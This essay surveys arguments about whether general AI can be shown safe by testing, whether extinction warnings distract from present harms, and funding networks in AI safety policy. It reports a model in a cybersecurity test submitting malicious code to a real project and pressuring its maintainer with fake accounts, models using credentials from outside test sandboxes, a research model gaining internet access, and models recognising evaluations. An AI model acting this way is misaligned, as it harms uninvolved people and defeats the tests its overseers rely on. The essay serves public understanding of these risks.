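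A datasheet can rule out a use only if somebody knows what the component is for. The TESCREAL paper applies this to AGI. If a system is supposed to do everything, Gebru and Torres write in a passage quoted in Anuja Jaiswal's 2025 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, "one cannot design appropriate tests" to find out which uses are safe. Their argument has six steps:

1. Tests can show that a system is safe enough only if engineers know its task and the conditions it will work in. These determine which failures to look for and how many are tolerable.
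2. A system built for one task comes with such a description, so engineers can test it against the description and refuse it for other uses.
3. AGI has to handle any task in any setting, so it has no such description.
4. Therefore no set of tests can show that AGI is safe.
5. Nobody should build a system that could do great harm unless they can show that it is safe.
6. Therefore nobody should build AGI.

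In The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?*, Gebru concludes that "trying to build AGI is an inherently unsafe practice". Step 5 is a moral rule rather than an engineering finding. Governments apply a similar rule to medicines and aircraft but not to most software.

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf supports the technical steps of the argument. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows the term "operational design domain" from driverless cars, where it means the conditions in which a car is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify specific aircraft designs, not a generic vehicle. General models have no such domain, and Khlaaf writes that this has made their risks "intractable" to evaluate. Engineers also can't use the mathematical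 proofs they use for some ordinary software, because a model's designers decide how it learns but not what it learns. This is true of narrow models too, so both kinds depend heavily on tests.

Step 3 depends on what AGI means. Globaia quotes a textbook description, "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", which fits the step exactly. OpenAI's definition covers only most economically valuable work, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics may treat AGI as a more uniform concept than it is. But the argument would still apply under a narrower definition. Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, defines AGI as a computer system that matches the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated human. A company could use that definition to help decide whether it had built AGI, but a tester could not use it to work out where people were going to use the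 system.

### Reading a chest X-ray

In *Frugal AI*, an interview the AI Now Institute published before India's 2026 AI summit, Gebru contrasts a radiology tool built to find one specific thing with a "superhuman doctor". Suppose a company makes a program that looks for collapsed lungs in adult chest X-rays and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its testers can collect X-rays from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, ask several radiologists to agree on which ones show a collapsed lung, and count the collapsed lungs the program misses and the healthy ones it flags. They can then break these counts down by age, sex and make of X-ray machine.

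After 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays without a serious error, the testers can be 95% confident that the program's rate of serious errors is below about one in a thousand. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The conclusion holds only if the program's future patients resemble those in the sample.

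Narrow programs also fail. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed that a program for detecting collapsed lungs did much worse on patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The program had partly learned to recognise the drain. The researchers knew from the program's purpose to check patients without one, because an alert is most useful for patients who haven't been treated yet.

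Now suppose that somebody gives the same X-ray to a general assistant.

| | Collapsed-lung program | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Adult chest X-rays from listed machines | Any image, perhaps a phone photograph of a child's X-ray, with any question beside it |
| Output | One probability | Free text, perhaps with a diagnosis or a drug dose |
| Serious failure | A missed collapse | Any answer that leads someone to do harm |
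| Test sample | X-rays from similar hospitals | No sample represents every user and request |
| Uses ruled out | Children, other scans, other diseases | Whatever the terms of service exclude, though the assistant may answer anyway |

Testers can run the same 3,000 X-rays through the assistant with a fixed question, and it may do better than the specialised program. But the result applies only to that exact question and that version of the model. It doesn't show how well the assistant would answer a man who uploads his father's X-ray and asks whether his father can fly home tomorrow.

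Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, by which time users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. In the AI Now interview, Gebru also cites Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model that doctors use to transcribe notes and that sometimes invents whole passages. Whisper is a weaker example because transcription is a well-defined task, and anyone who has the recording can check the transcript against it. Whisper invents passages because of the way it generates text, not because its task lacks a specification.

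### Testing one use at a time

Khlaaf both supports the argument and offers an answer to it. She thinks it would be unproductive to assume that a general model must first be evaluated for every conceivable task, and she proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A hospital could fix the assistant's instructions, accept only adult chest X-rays and test the result as it would test the specialised program. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks general models can never be safe to use. The objection still applies to products sold without such limits, including the chat assistants that the leading companies offer the public.

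Limits on a general model are also easier to break. The collapsed-lung program cannot prescribe a drug or send an email, because it can only produce a number. A general model inside a hospital product may be able to do both, with only its training, instructions and surrounding software to prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute describes such a failure in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a cybersecurity test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, though when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. The original test ran with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. A hospital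 product should be much safer, but it would depend on those safeguards.

Defenders of general systems can also argue that these systems are more useful. A program that checks for collapsed lungs will miss a tumour in the same image, and patients don't arrive knowing which specialised program they need. Gebru's alternative is a federation of small organisations that know their users well and would share data and offer customers a single interface. Her examples are Te Hiku Media, which builds tools for the Māori language, Lesan, which works on Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP. When Meta announced a model that could translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, some investors told small companies like these to close. Globaia says the big models performed poorly in Lesan's languages, but the study it cites dates from 2023, which is old for such a comparison. Even if general systems prove more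 useful, it can still be harder to show that they are safe.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

AI companies also test general models for particular dangers. They list a few severe harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control, and check whether the model is capable of them. If it is not, the company doesn't need a complete description of the model's uses, because no use could lead to those harms. This avoids the problem in step 1 of the argument, at least for the listed harms. Once a model is capable of one of them, this approach no longer works, and the company must show that its safeguards will work or that the model will not misuse its abilities.

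Companies have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Nuclear and railway engineers have long used them. Ryan and McDermid (2024) write in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that every safety case should describe the domain in which the system will operate, but a general assistant has no defined domain. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) also covers general-purpose models, and notes that people who automated part of a task such as diagnosis have usually relied on human oversight as a central safeguard. That safeguard is weaker when an assistant acts for hours without supervision.

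The results from 2026 are mixed. Tests found problems and changed decisions. For example, OpenAI shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September. But in an October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR, an independent evaluator, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

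Safety tests are also harder to interpret because models now often suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

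A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines the kind of calculation that worked for the X-ray program, because that calculation assumes a system behaves the same way in tests and in use. The suspicion doesn't prove that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. But if it does, running ten times as many tests that it can recognise will only make the testers more confident in the wrong answer.

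All this concerns models that companies want to release, whereas Gebru says nobody should build AGI at all. An incident at OpenAI gives her some support, because it evidently shows that a model can get past its limits before anyone decides whether to sell it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access.

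### Whether AGI is imaginary

Many critics combine this argument with the claim that AGI is a fantasy. The abstract of the TESCREAL paper calls AGI "an imagined system". *The Myth of AGI*, an essay by Hanna and Emily Bender, calls it a "poorly defined, fuzzy concept" that nonetheless has great influence on policy. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan" and says that different cognitive abilities can conflict, so no single kind of intelligence can do everything. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly.

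Gopnik may be right that no mind can be best at everything, but companies don't need such a mind. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) compares AGI to a word processor, which does a set of tasks well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone. AGI would do the same for a much broader set of tasks. The Remote Labor Index is one measure of this. It gives AI systems real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. It is no longer reasonable to call AGI imaginary, although this result is still short of OpenAI's definition.

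The argument about testing does not depend on AGI being impossible, since there would then be nothing to test. It becomes more pressing as AI models improve, because developers can rely less on their models being too weak to do serious harm. Critics who still dismiss these systems as incapable weaken their own case for stricter tests.

### Two later proposals

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that the field should give up AGI as its goal, mainly because it is a bad way to choose what to work on. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former colleague at Google, is one of the paper's sixteen authors. They argue that the shared term hides disagreement about what researchers want and lets them make claims too vague to refute. They also argue that it lets financial interests set the goal, citing reports that OpenAI and Microsoft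 had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" cites Gebru and Torres and comes closest to their argument in its discussion of "generality debt". By promising a system that can do anything, researchers put off deciding what it is for, and somebody has to do that work later, when it is harder. The paper recommends several specific goals, chosen with other disciplines and the people affected.

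Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of these problems. They doubt it would be enough, because people like AGI as a single vision for the whole field and because the word attracts hype. For a field that wants one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. Their case for many specific goals is stronger, but it would not stop a company from building AGI, since a company doesn't need the field to agree with it.

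The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to stop companies from building AGI. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which Gebru and Torres count as part of the TESCREAL bundle, and published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. He fears that superhuman AI would take control from people and might cause their extinction. He thinks that even if it did what its owners wanted, a few companies could end up with most of the power. In his view, the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he wants governments to keep developers from building systems that combine all three.

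Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run a model, enforced by law and by security features in the chips. He considers this practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Makers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability. He wants "Tool AI" instead of AGI, and it can be very powerful as long as people can control it.

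Aguirre would allow more than Gebru. An assistant that answers questions about any kind of scan but leaves every decision to a doctor is general but not very autonomous, so it could count as Tool AI. Gebru would still object that it has no well-defined task. Aguirre's caps on computation are also easier to write into law than a requirement that every system have such a task, but governments would have to keep lowering them. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about thirteenfold a year. Some of that decline comes from cheaper hardware, but developers are also learning to do more with the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap would permit a more capable model each year.

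## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Two years before Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The letter called for a voluntary pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of computing's Turing Award, were early signatories, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed.

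The signatories cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI poses profound risks, but the paper's listed authors disowned the letter. Bender complained on Twitter that it fed the hype around AI (Fortune, 2023). On 31 March, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) accused the institute of steering discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". It said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. It called for a law that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing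 their research*).

Gebru and colleagues were right that the letter omits the people who label data and the artists whose work companies copy, but they were less fair about the rest of it. The signatories asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and they wanted watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits and liability for harm, several of which Gebru and colleagues also support. The signatories did not help their case with an odd footnote that lists eugenics among the technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society has paused. Gebru and colleagues pointed out that the harm eugenics did was real.

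On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making it "a global priority" to keep AI from wiping out humanity and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the world needed to confront this danger as well as immediate ones such as misinformation. Some signatories, however, ranked extinction above present harms. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it is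 equally true of cancer, and it does not follow that doctors should stop treating cancer.

In June, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many critics said the same that summer, usually without evidence. They were making several different claims, which need different tests.

| Who is supposed to be distracted | What would support the claim | What would count against it |
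|---|---|---|
| The public | People who hear about extinction care less about present harms | Their concern about present harms holds steady or rises |
| The press | Stories about present harms shrink as stories about extinction grow | Both grow, or present harms got little coverage before anyone discussed extinction |
| Researchers | People, papers and money move from ethics to safety | Ethics research keeps its share |
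| Those who hold companies to account | Companies talk about distant dangers and so escape penalties or rules for present damage | Companies escape blame just as well without mentioning extinction |

### What the public worries about

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of whether extinction warnings distract the public from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

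One group read five headlines with opening passages that presented AI as a threat to human survival. Another group read about present harms, another about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

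The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower people's rating of its capacity to cause present harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase could be chance. In every group of the third experiment, including the one that had just read about extinction, people thought present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs were more likely than catastrophe.

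One result did suggest that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In the May experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In June, people who had read those headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, and that experiment was precise enough to rule out a drop as large as the one in May. The May result was therefore probably a fluke, though the June participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, which may have changed how they answered.

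A survey experiment of this kind measures how five headlines affect participants' opinions a few minutes later, so it cannot show the effect of two years of headlines. Participants can also say they are very worried about every problem, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose. And the control group read nothing, while on a real front page a story about extinction may take the place of one about a wrongful arrest. Hoes was more careful than her paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutions have shifted their agendas, money and expertise.

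### What the press covers

News articles cover present harms much more often than extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to identify the harms reported in English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk, about half covered harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third covered legal harms and violations of rights. Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of the articles, and existential risk in 7.2%.

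These percentages are approximate. The researchers couldn't read roughly three-quarters of the articles they had selected because of paywalls and dead links, and about 15% of the 1,060 GPT-4o labels they checked by hand were plainly wrong. But mentions of extinction would have to be several times more common than they found to dominate the news. AI's environmental damage is the exception among present harms. Only 1.9% of the articles mentioned it, about a quarter as many as mentioned existential risk, although Bender and Gebru had put it first in 2021.

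That is a single total for nearly three years, so it cannot show whether coverage of extinction replaced other coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. The share that used the language of danger, such as "risk", "harm" and "safe", rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. But the study counted these words whatever the danger was, so it cannot show whether stories about extinction displaced stories about present harms. It also found more references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" that never specified the danger, which do little to draw attention to either the present harms Gebru warns about or the extinction Yudkowsky warns about.

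Counting articles can also mislead, because articles counted under the same harm can be about different things. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compared 69 American news sites by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of the articles from right-wing sites and 25% of those from left-wing sites. But the right-wing articles were often about discrimination against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour. The left-wing sites reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false face recognition match. When covering failures of AI systems, right-wing sites tended to write about machines wiping out humanity, and left-wing sites about chatbots with weak safeguards.

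If the press neglects harms to ordinary people, one explanation is its reliance on industry, which predates the pause letter. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British coverage, led by J. Scott Brennen, which found that nearly 60% of articles concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Reporters who depend on companies for news will hear little about exploited data workers, whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

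### What researchers study

AI safety has gained most in academic research. *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers.

Ethics research, however, grew from 318 papers to 1,213, and its share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. The figures that best fit the distraction claim come from the technical conferences, where ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025 while safety reached 6.4%. Even so, safety and ethics together made up only about an eighth of that year's papers across all ten conferences. Safety could have drawn its new researchers from the rest, which includes all the work on making AI more capable. Ethics might have grown faster if safety had not become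 fashionable, but a count of papers can't show whether it would have.

Very little of the new safety research is about extinction. Silva and Oduro found that 28 of 2,182 papers covered the subjects closest to catastrophe: scheming by models, controlling models that might resist, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological weapons. Far more papers studied how models work internally (761) or how to provoke them into misbehaving (422). Laboratories and charities publish much of their work on catastrophe outside these conferences, so 28 is too low for the whole field. Still, someone who entered safety research because of the extinction statement is most likely studying the models people use now.

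Silva and Oduro focus mainly on anti-Black harm. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race at all, and none names Black communities. The count is low partly because they normally classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics. They therefore also checked what vocabulary the 254 race-focused papers across both fields used for the harm, and only three described it in the language of safety. Only 11% of safety papers refer to harm to a person or group, compared with 78% of ethics papers, which partly explains why so few mention race. But even among the 246 safety papers that do refer to such harm, at most eight mention race.

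Their most telling example is a group of papers on the tools developers use to make models safer. Several found that filters for toxic language, or the training that aligns a model with its makers' wishes, work worse for speakers of African American English. These are safety failures in the ordinary sense of the term, but the researchers published them as ethics research.

Company policies make a similar distinction. The leading developers publish frameworks listing the abilities in a new model that would require them to add safeguards or stop. According to Silva and Oduro, who cite other reports, these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for discrimination. The chip maker Nvidia and the Canadian company Cohere are exceptions. Nvidia, for example, requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".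 A company without such a trigger may still test for bias under another policy, but its framework would not require it to hold back a model that failed.

The two groups of researchers also mostly work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations were within one group, and that the best-connected 1% of authors appear in 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. They call this connection fragile.

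Most of the concentration in that second figure comes from how scientists collaborate in general. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors, the best-connected 1% were still on 53% of the chains. The camps are also less separate than the 83% implies, since more than half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

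A split between two fields is not evidence that one draws attention from the other. Roytburg and Miller do not try to settle the distraction argument, but they suggest that it is one of the reasons for the split, because researchers are unlikely to write papers with colleagues whose work they think does damage. They worry that governments then get only half the advice they need from each group.

### Whether companies escape blame

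The accusation against companies is the hardest to test, because it concerns motives. Gebru and colleagues gave a plausible account of how companies might escape blame. If people think of an AI system as a mind with its own intentions, they will blame the system when something goes wrong, although "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Lanier made nearly the same complaint in 2000. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that anthropomorphic language can hide human decisions, but notes that its role in directing attention still needs research.

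In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into steps and find most of them weak. One version holds that talk of extinction raises hype and investment, and so distracts from present harms. They reply that it is simpler to suppose ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. They also see no reason why more investment must mean less attention to present harms. But they think executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well be distracting governments from those harms.

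Companies have not needed to invoke extinction to deflect criticism. When Google forced Gebru out in 2020, its managers talked about literature reviews and deadlines. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about OpenAI, whose staff agreements restricted all criticism, not only criticism about present harms. Companies can also use the distraction argument for their own benefit. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculative and "somewhat futuristic" predictions should not crowd out more immediate challenges. Meta was then giving away powerful models and had good commercial reasons to dislike rules aimed at future ones.

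Proving the accusation would require internal documents, or cases in which officials dropped a rule about present harms after a company warned them about distant ones. The rules governments adopted are better evidence than the statements executives signed. The American executive order of October 2023, for example, covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as catastrophic risks.

### Shared causes and remedies

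Many people in both camps think the choice between addressing extinction risk and addressing present harms is a false one. The signatories of the pause letter blamed an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, and Gebru and colleagues blamed decisions "driven by the profit motive". These diagnoses are nearly the same, since a company that rushes out a product to beat a rival will skimp on tests for both bias and dangerous abilities.

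Present harms might also make a catastrophe more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that the political and social damage from existing systems can magnify other threats to humanity's survival. For example, even without superintelligence, a flood of convincing fake reports could make a nuclear crisis or a pandemic harder to manage. They describe how such effects could work but do not estimate their size. The Future of Life Institute cited their paper in the pause letter, so at least some of the people who drafted it considered present harms relevant.

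Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety. This would remove the boundary between safety research and work on present harms, so the field would include both research on scheming and Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face-classification programs. Many safety researchers already define their field this way when asked, but treat bias and privacy as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the label matters because it affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult. Roytburg and Miller make a more practical suggestion, a shared test that requires a model both to resist attempts to make it misbehave and to treat different groups fairly.

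Some campaigners have tried to cooperate. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter asking for three American policies to address both present harms and emerging threats. Watermarks, independent audits and liability could plausibly address both when the same product causes both, as a general chat assistant might.

Measures against extinction and measures against present harms overlap only partly. A cap on the computation used to train a model would not have applied to the program that rated defendants in Florida, which used far less computation, and a ban on police use of face recognition would not stop a laboratory from losing control of its newest model. A regulator with ten inspectors also has to decide how to divide them between the two kinds of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that people should judge each effort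 to reduce harm on its merits, but the merits of work against extinction depend on how probable extinction is.

### How likely the danger is

If AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone in the next ten years, few people would call research on the danger a distraction. If the chance is one in a billion, almost any present harm should come first. People who complain of distraction mostly think the danger is remote, and their critics mostly disagree. Data on headlines or conference papers will not settle how remote it is.

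The editors of *Nature* contrasted existential risks with "actual risks". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, defends the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less probable it has to be before it deserves serious attention. Engineers already apply this principle. American nuclear regulators, for instance, want severe damage to a reactor's core to occur less than once in ten thousand years of operation. The principle needs a lower limit on probability, or it leads back to Pascal's mugging. Even with that limit, critics have to show that extinction is extremely unlikely, not just unlikely, or that nobody can do anything about it.

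The usual case for danger, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarize it, is that AI systems will carry out longer plans with less supervision as they become more capable, and that their goals may then conflict with human welfare. Thorstad objected mainly that the evidence is too weak for so strong a conclusion. He also doubted that language models would make the crude mistakes of earlier programs.

The 2026 tests have weakened this second objection. The model that attacked a real software project in the UK AI Security Institute's test could often identify such an attack as harmful. Evidently, the ability to identify what people object to does not always stop a model from doing it when it has a task to finish.

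His main objection still holds. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards in that attack, and the model was carrying out an assigned task rather than its own plan to gain power. The published results don't show a model keeping a hidden goal for months or overcoming people who were determined to stop it. Several more steps separate a reckless agent from human extinction, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely they are.

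But it is now hard to call the danger imaginary, as Gebru and colleagues did in 2023. The evidence then was mostly thought experiments and toy programs. It now includes commercial models deceiving people and ignoring instructions, which would also be a present harm if it happened to a customer. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and every leading laboratory is working to make its models more capable.

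## Donors, advisers and AI law, 2022 to 2024

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the US Senate, relied on three senators to help him write rules for AI. In October Politico revealed that Open Philanthropy was paying the salary of a fellow in each of their offices who worked on AI or a related subject. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the investigation, which found more than a dozen such fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a plan to license AI developers. Politico wrote that critics feared the network would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms".

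Critics here turn the complaint about distraction into a claim about particular people. In their account, donors who fear extinction pay for research and training, career advisers steer recruits towards policy, and fellowships place those recruits in government offices. Think tanks then give officials drafts that become rules. Most of these steps are well documented. It is harder to show that the rules would otherwise have been different, or that they displaced rules on discrimination, work or privacy.

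### How AI safety recruits

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, and four colleagues from Princeton, examined the early steps. It appeared in April 2024 in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the issue's editors, who thought that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limited what computer scientists could say in their own journals.

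An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says her team began in 2022 by looking at whom Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was paying. They then analysed four channels through which the community grows and forms its views: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prizes.

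The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models, while reading safety papers from web forums in her spare time. Career advice matters at each step. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important they are, how tractable they are and how few people work on them, and for years it presented AI safety as neglected. Its job board has sent readers to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Ahmed told Overthink that the field is no longer neglected, given how much money is available.

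Forecasts give the community dates and probabilities, and a donor who expects AGI within ten years has a reason to spend quickly. Researchers post many of their papers on forums without peer review, and others build on them within days. Prizes attract newcomers, who learn from them which questions matter. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would greatly change its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Paying people to disagree with it is unusual for a closed community, though the fund still chose the question.

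Ahmed and colleagues show how people come to share assumptions. They didn't compare AI safety with other fields, most of which also recruit students and fund the work they like, and they didn't measure its effect on any law. AI safety is unusual in how often the same few donors pay at every stage. Ahmed describes most of the people she has interviewed as earnest, and says not all of them are effective altruists or longtermists. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she names the press as another channel, because philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms.

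### Whether the field is too closed

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* later took up the same concern. Between January 2024 and the article's publication, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) put more than $205 million into groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism comes from within the community being criticized.

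METR, which reviews the leading AI companies' safety claims, shows how small that circle is. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later headed safety at the American government's AI testing centre and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired people from the movement's grant-makers and from 80,000 Hours. These ties create a risk of leniency, but METR still called Anthropic's 2026 risk report "far from adequate".

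Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and a researcher who expects AGI in two years may not want to wait. Papers that skip this process get less scrutiny. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming by AI models to the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which scientists read too much into what their animals did. These critics point out that a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed AGI was near wrote most of the papers on scheming.

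Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. The sample was very small, only one person coded it, and a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself.

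AI ethics researchers collaborate among themselves nearly as much as AI safety researchers do. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were within their own field, compared with 68.2% for ethics researchers. Funding is the difference between the fields that matters for policy. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, finds that governments overtook philanthropists as funders of AI safety around 2023.

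### The Horizon fellows

The fellows Politico wrote about came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, says that recruits with technical knowledge spend about ten weeks studying policymaking part-time. They then talk to offices and think tanks, and if one wants them, Horizon pays them to work there for one or two years. Most earned $105,000 a year in 2023. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies.

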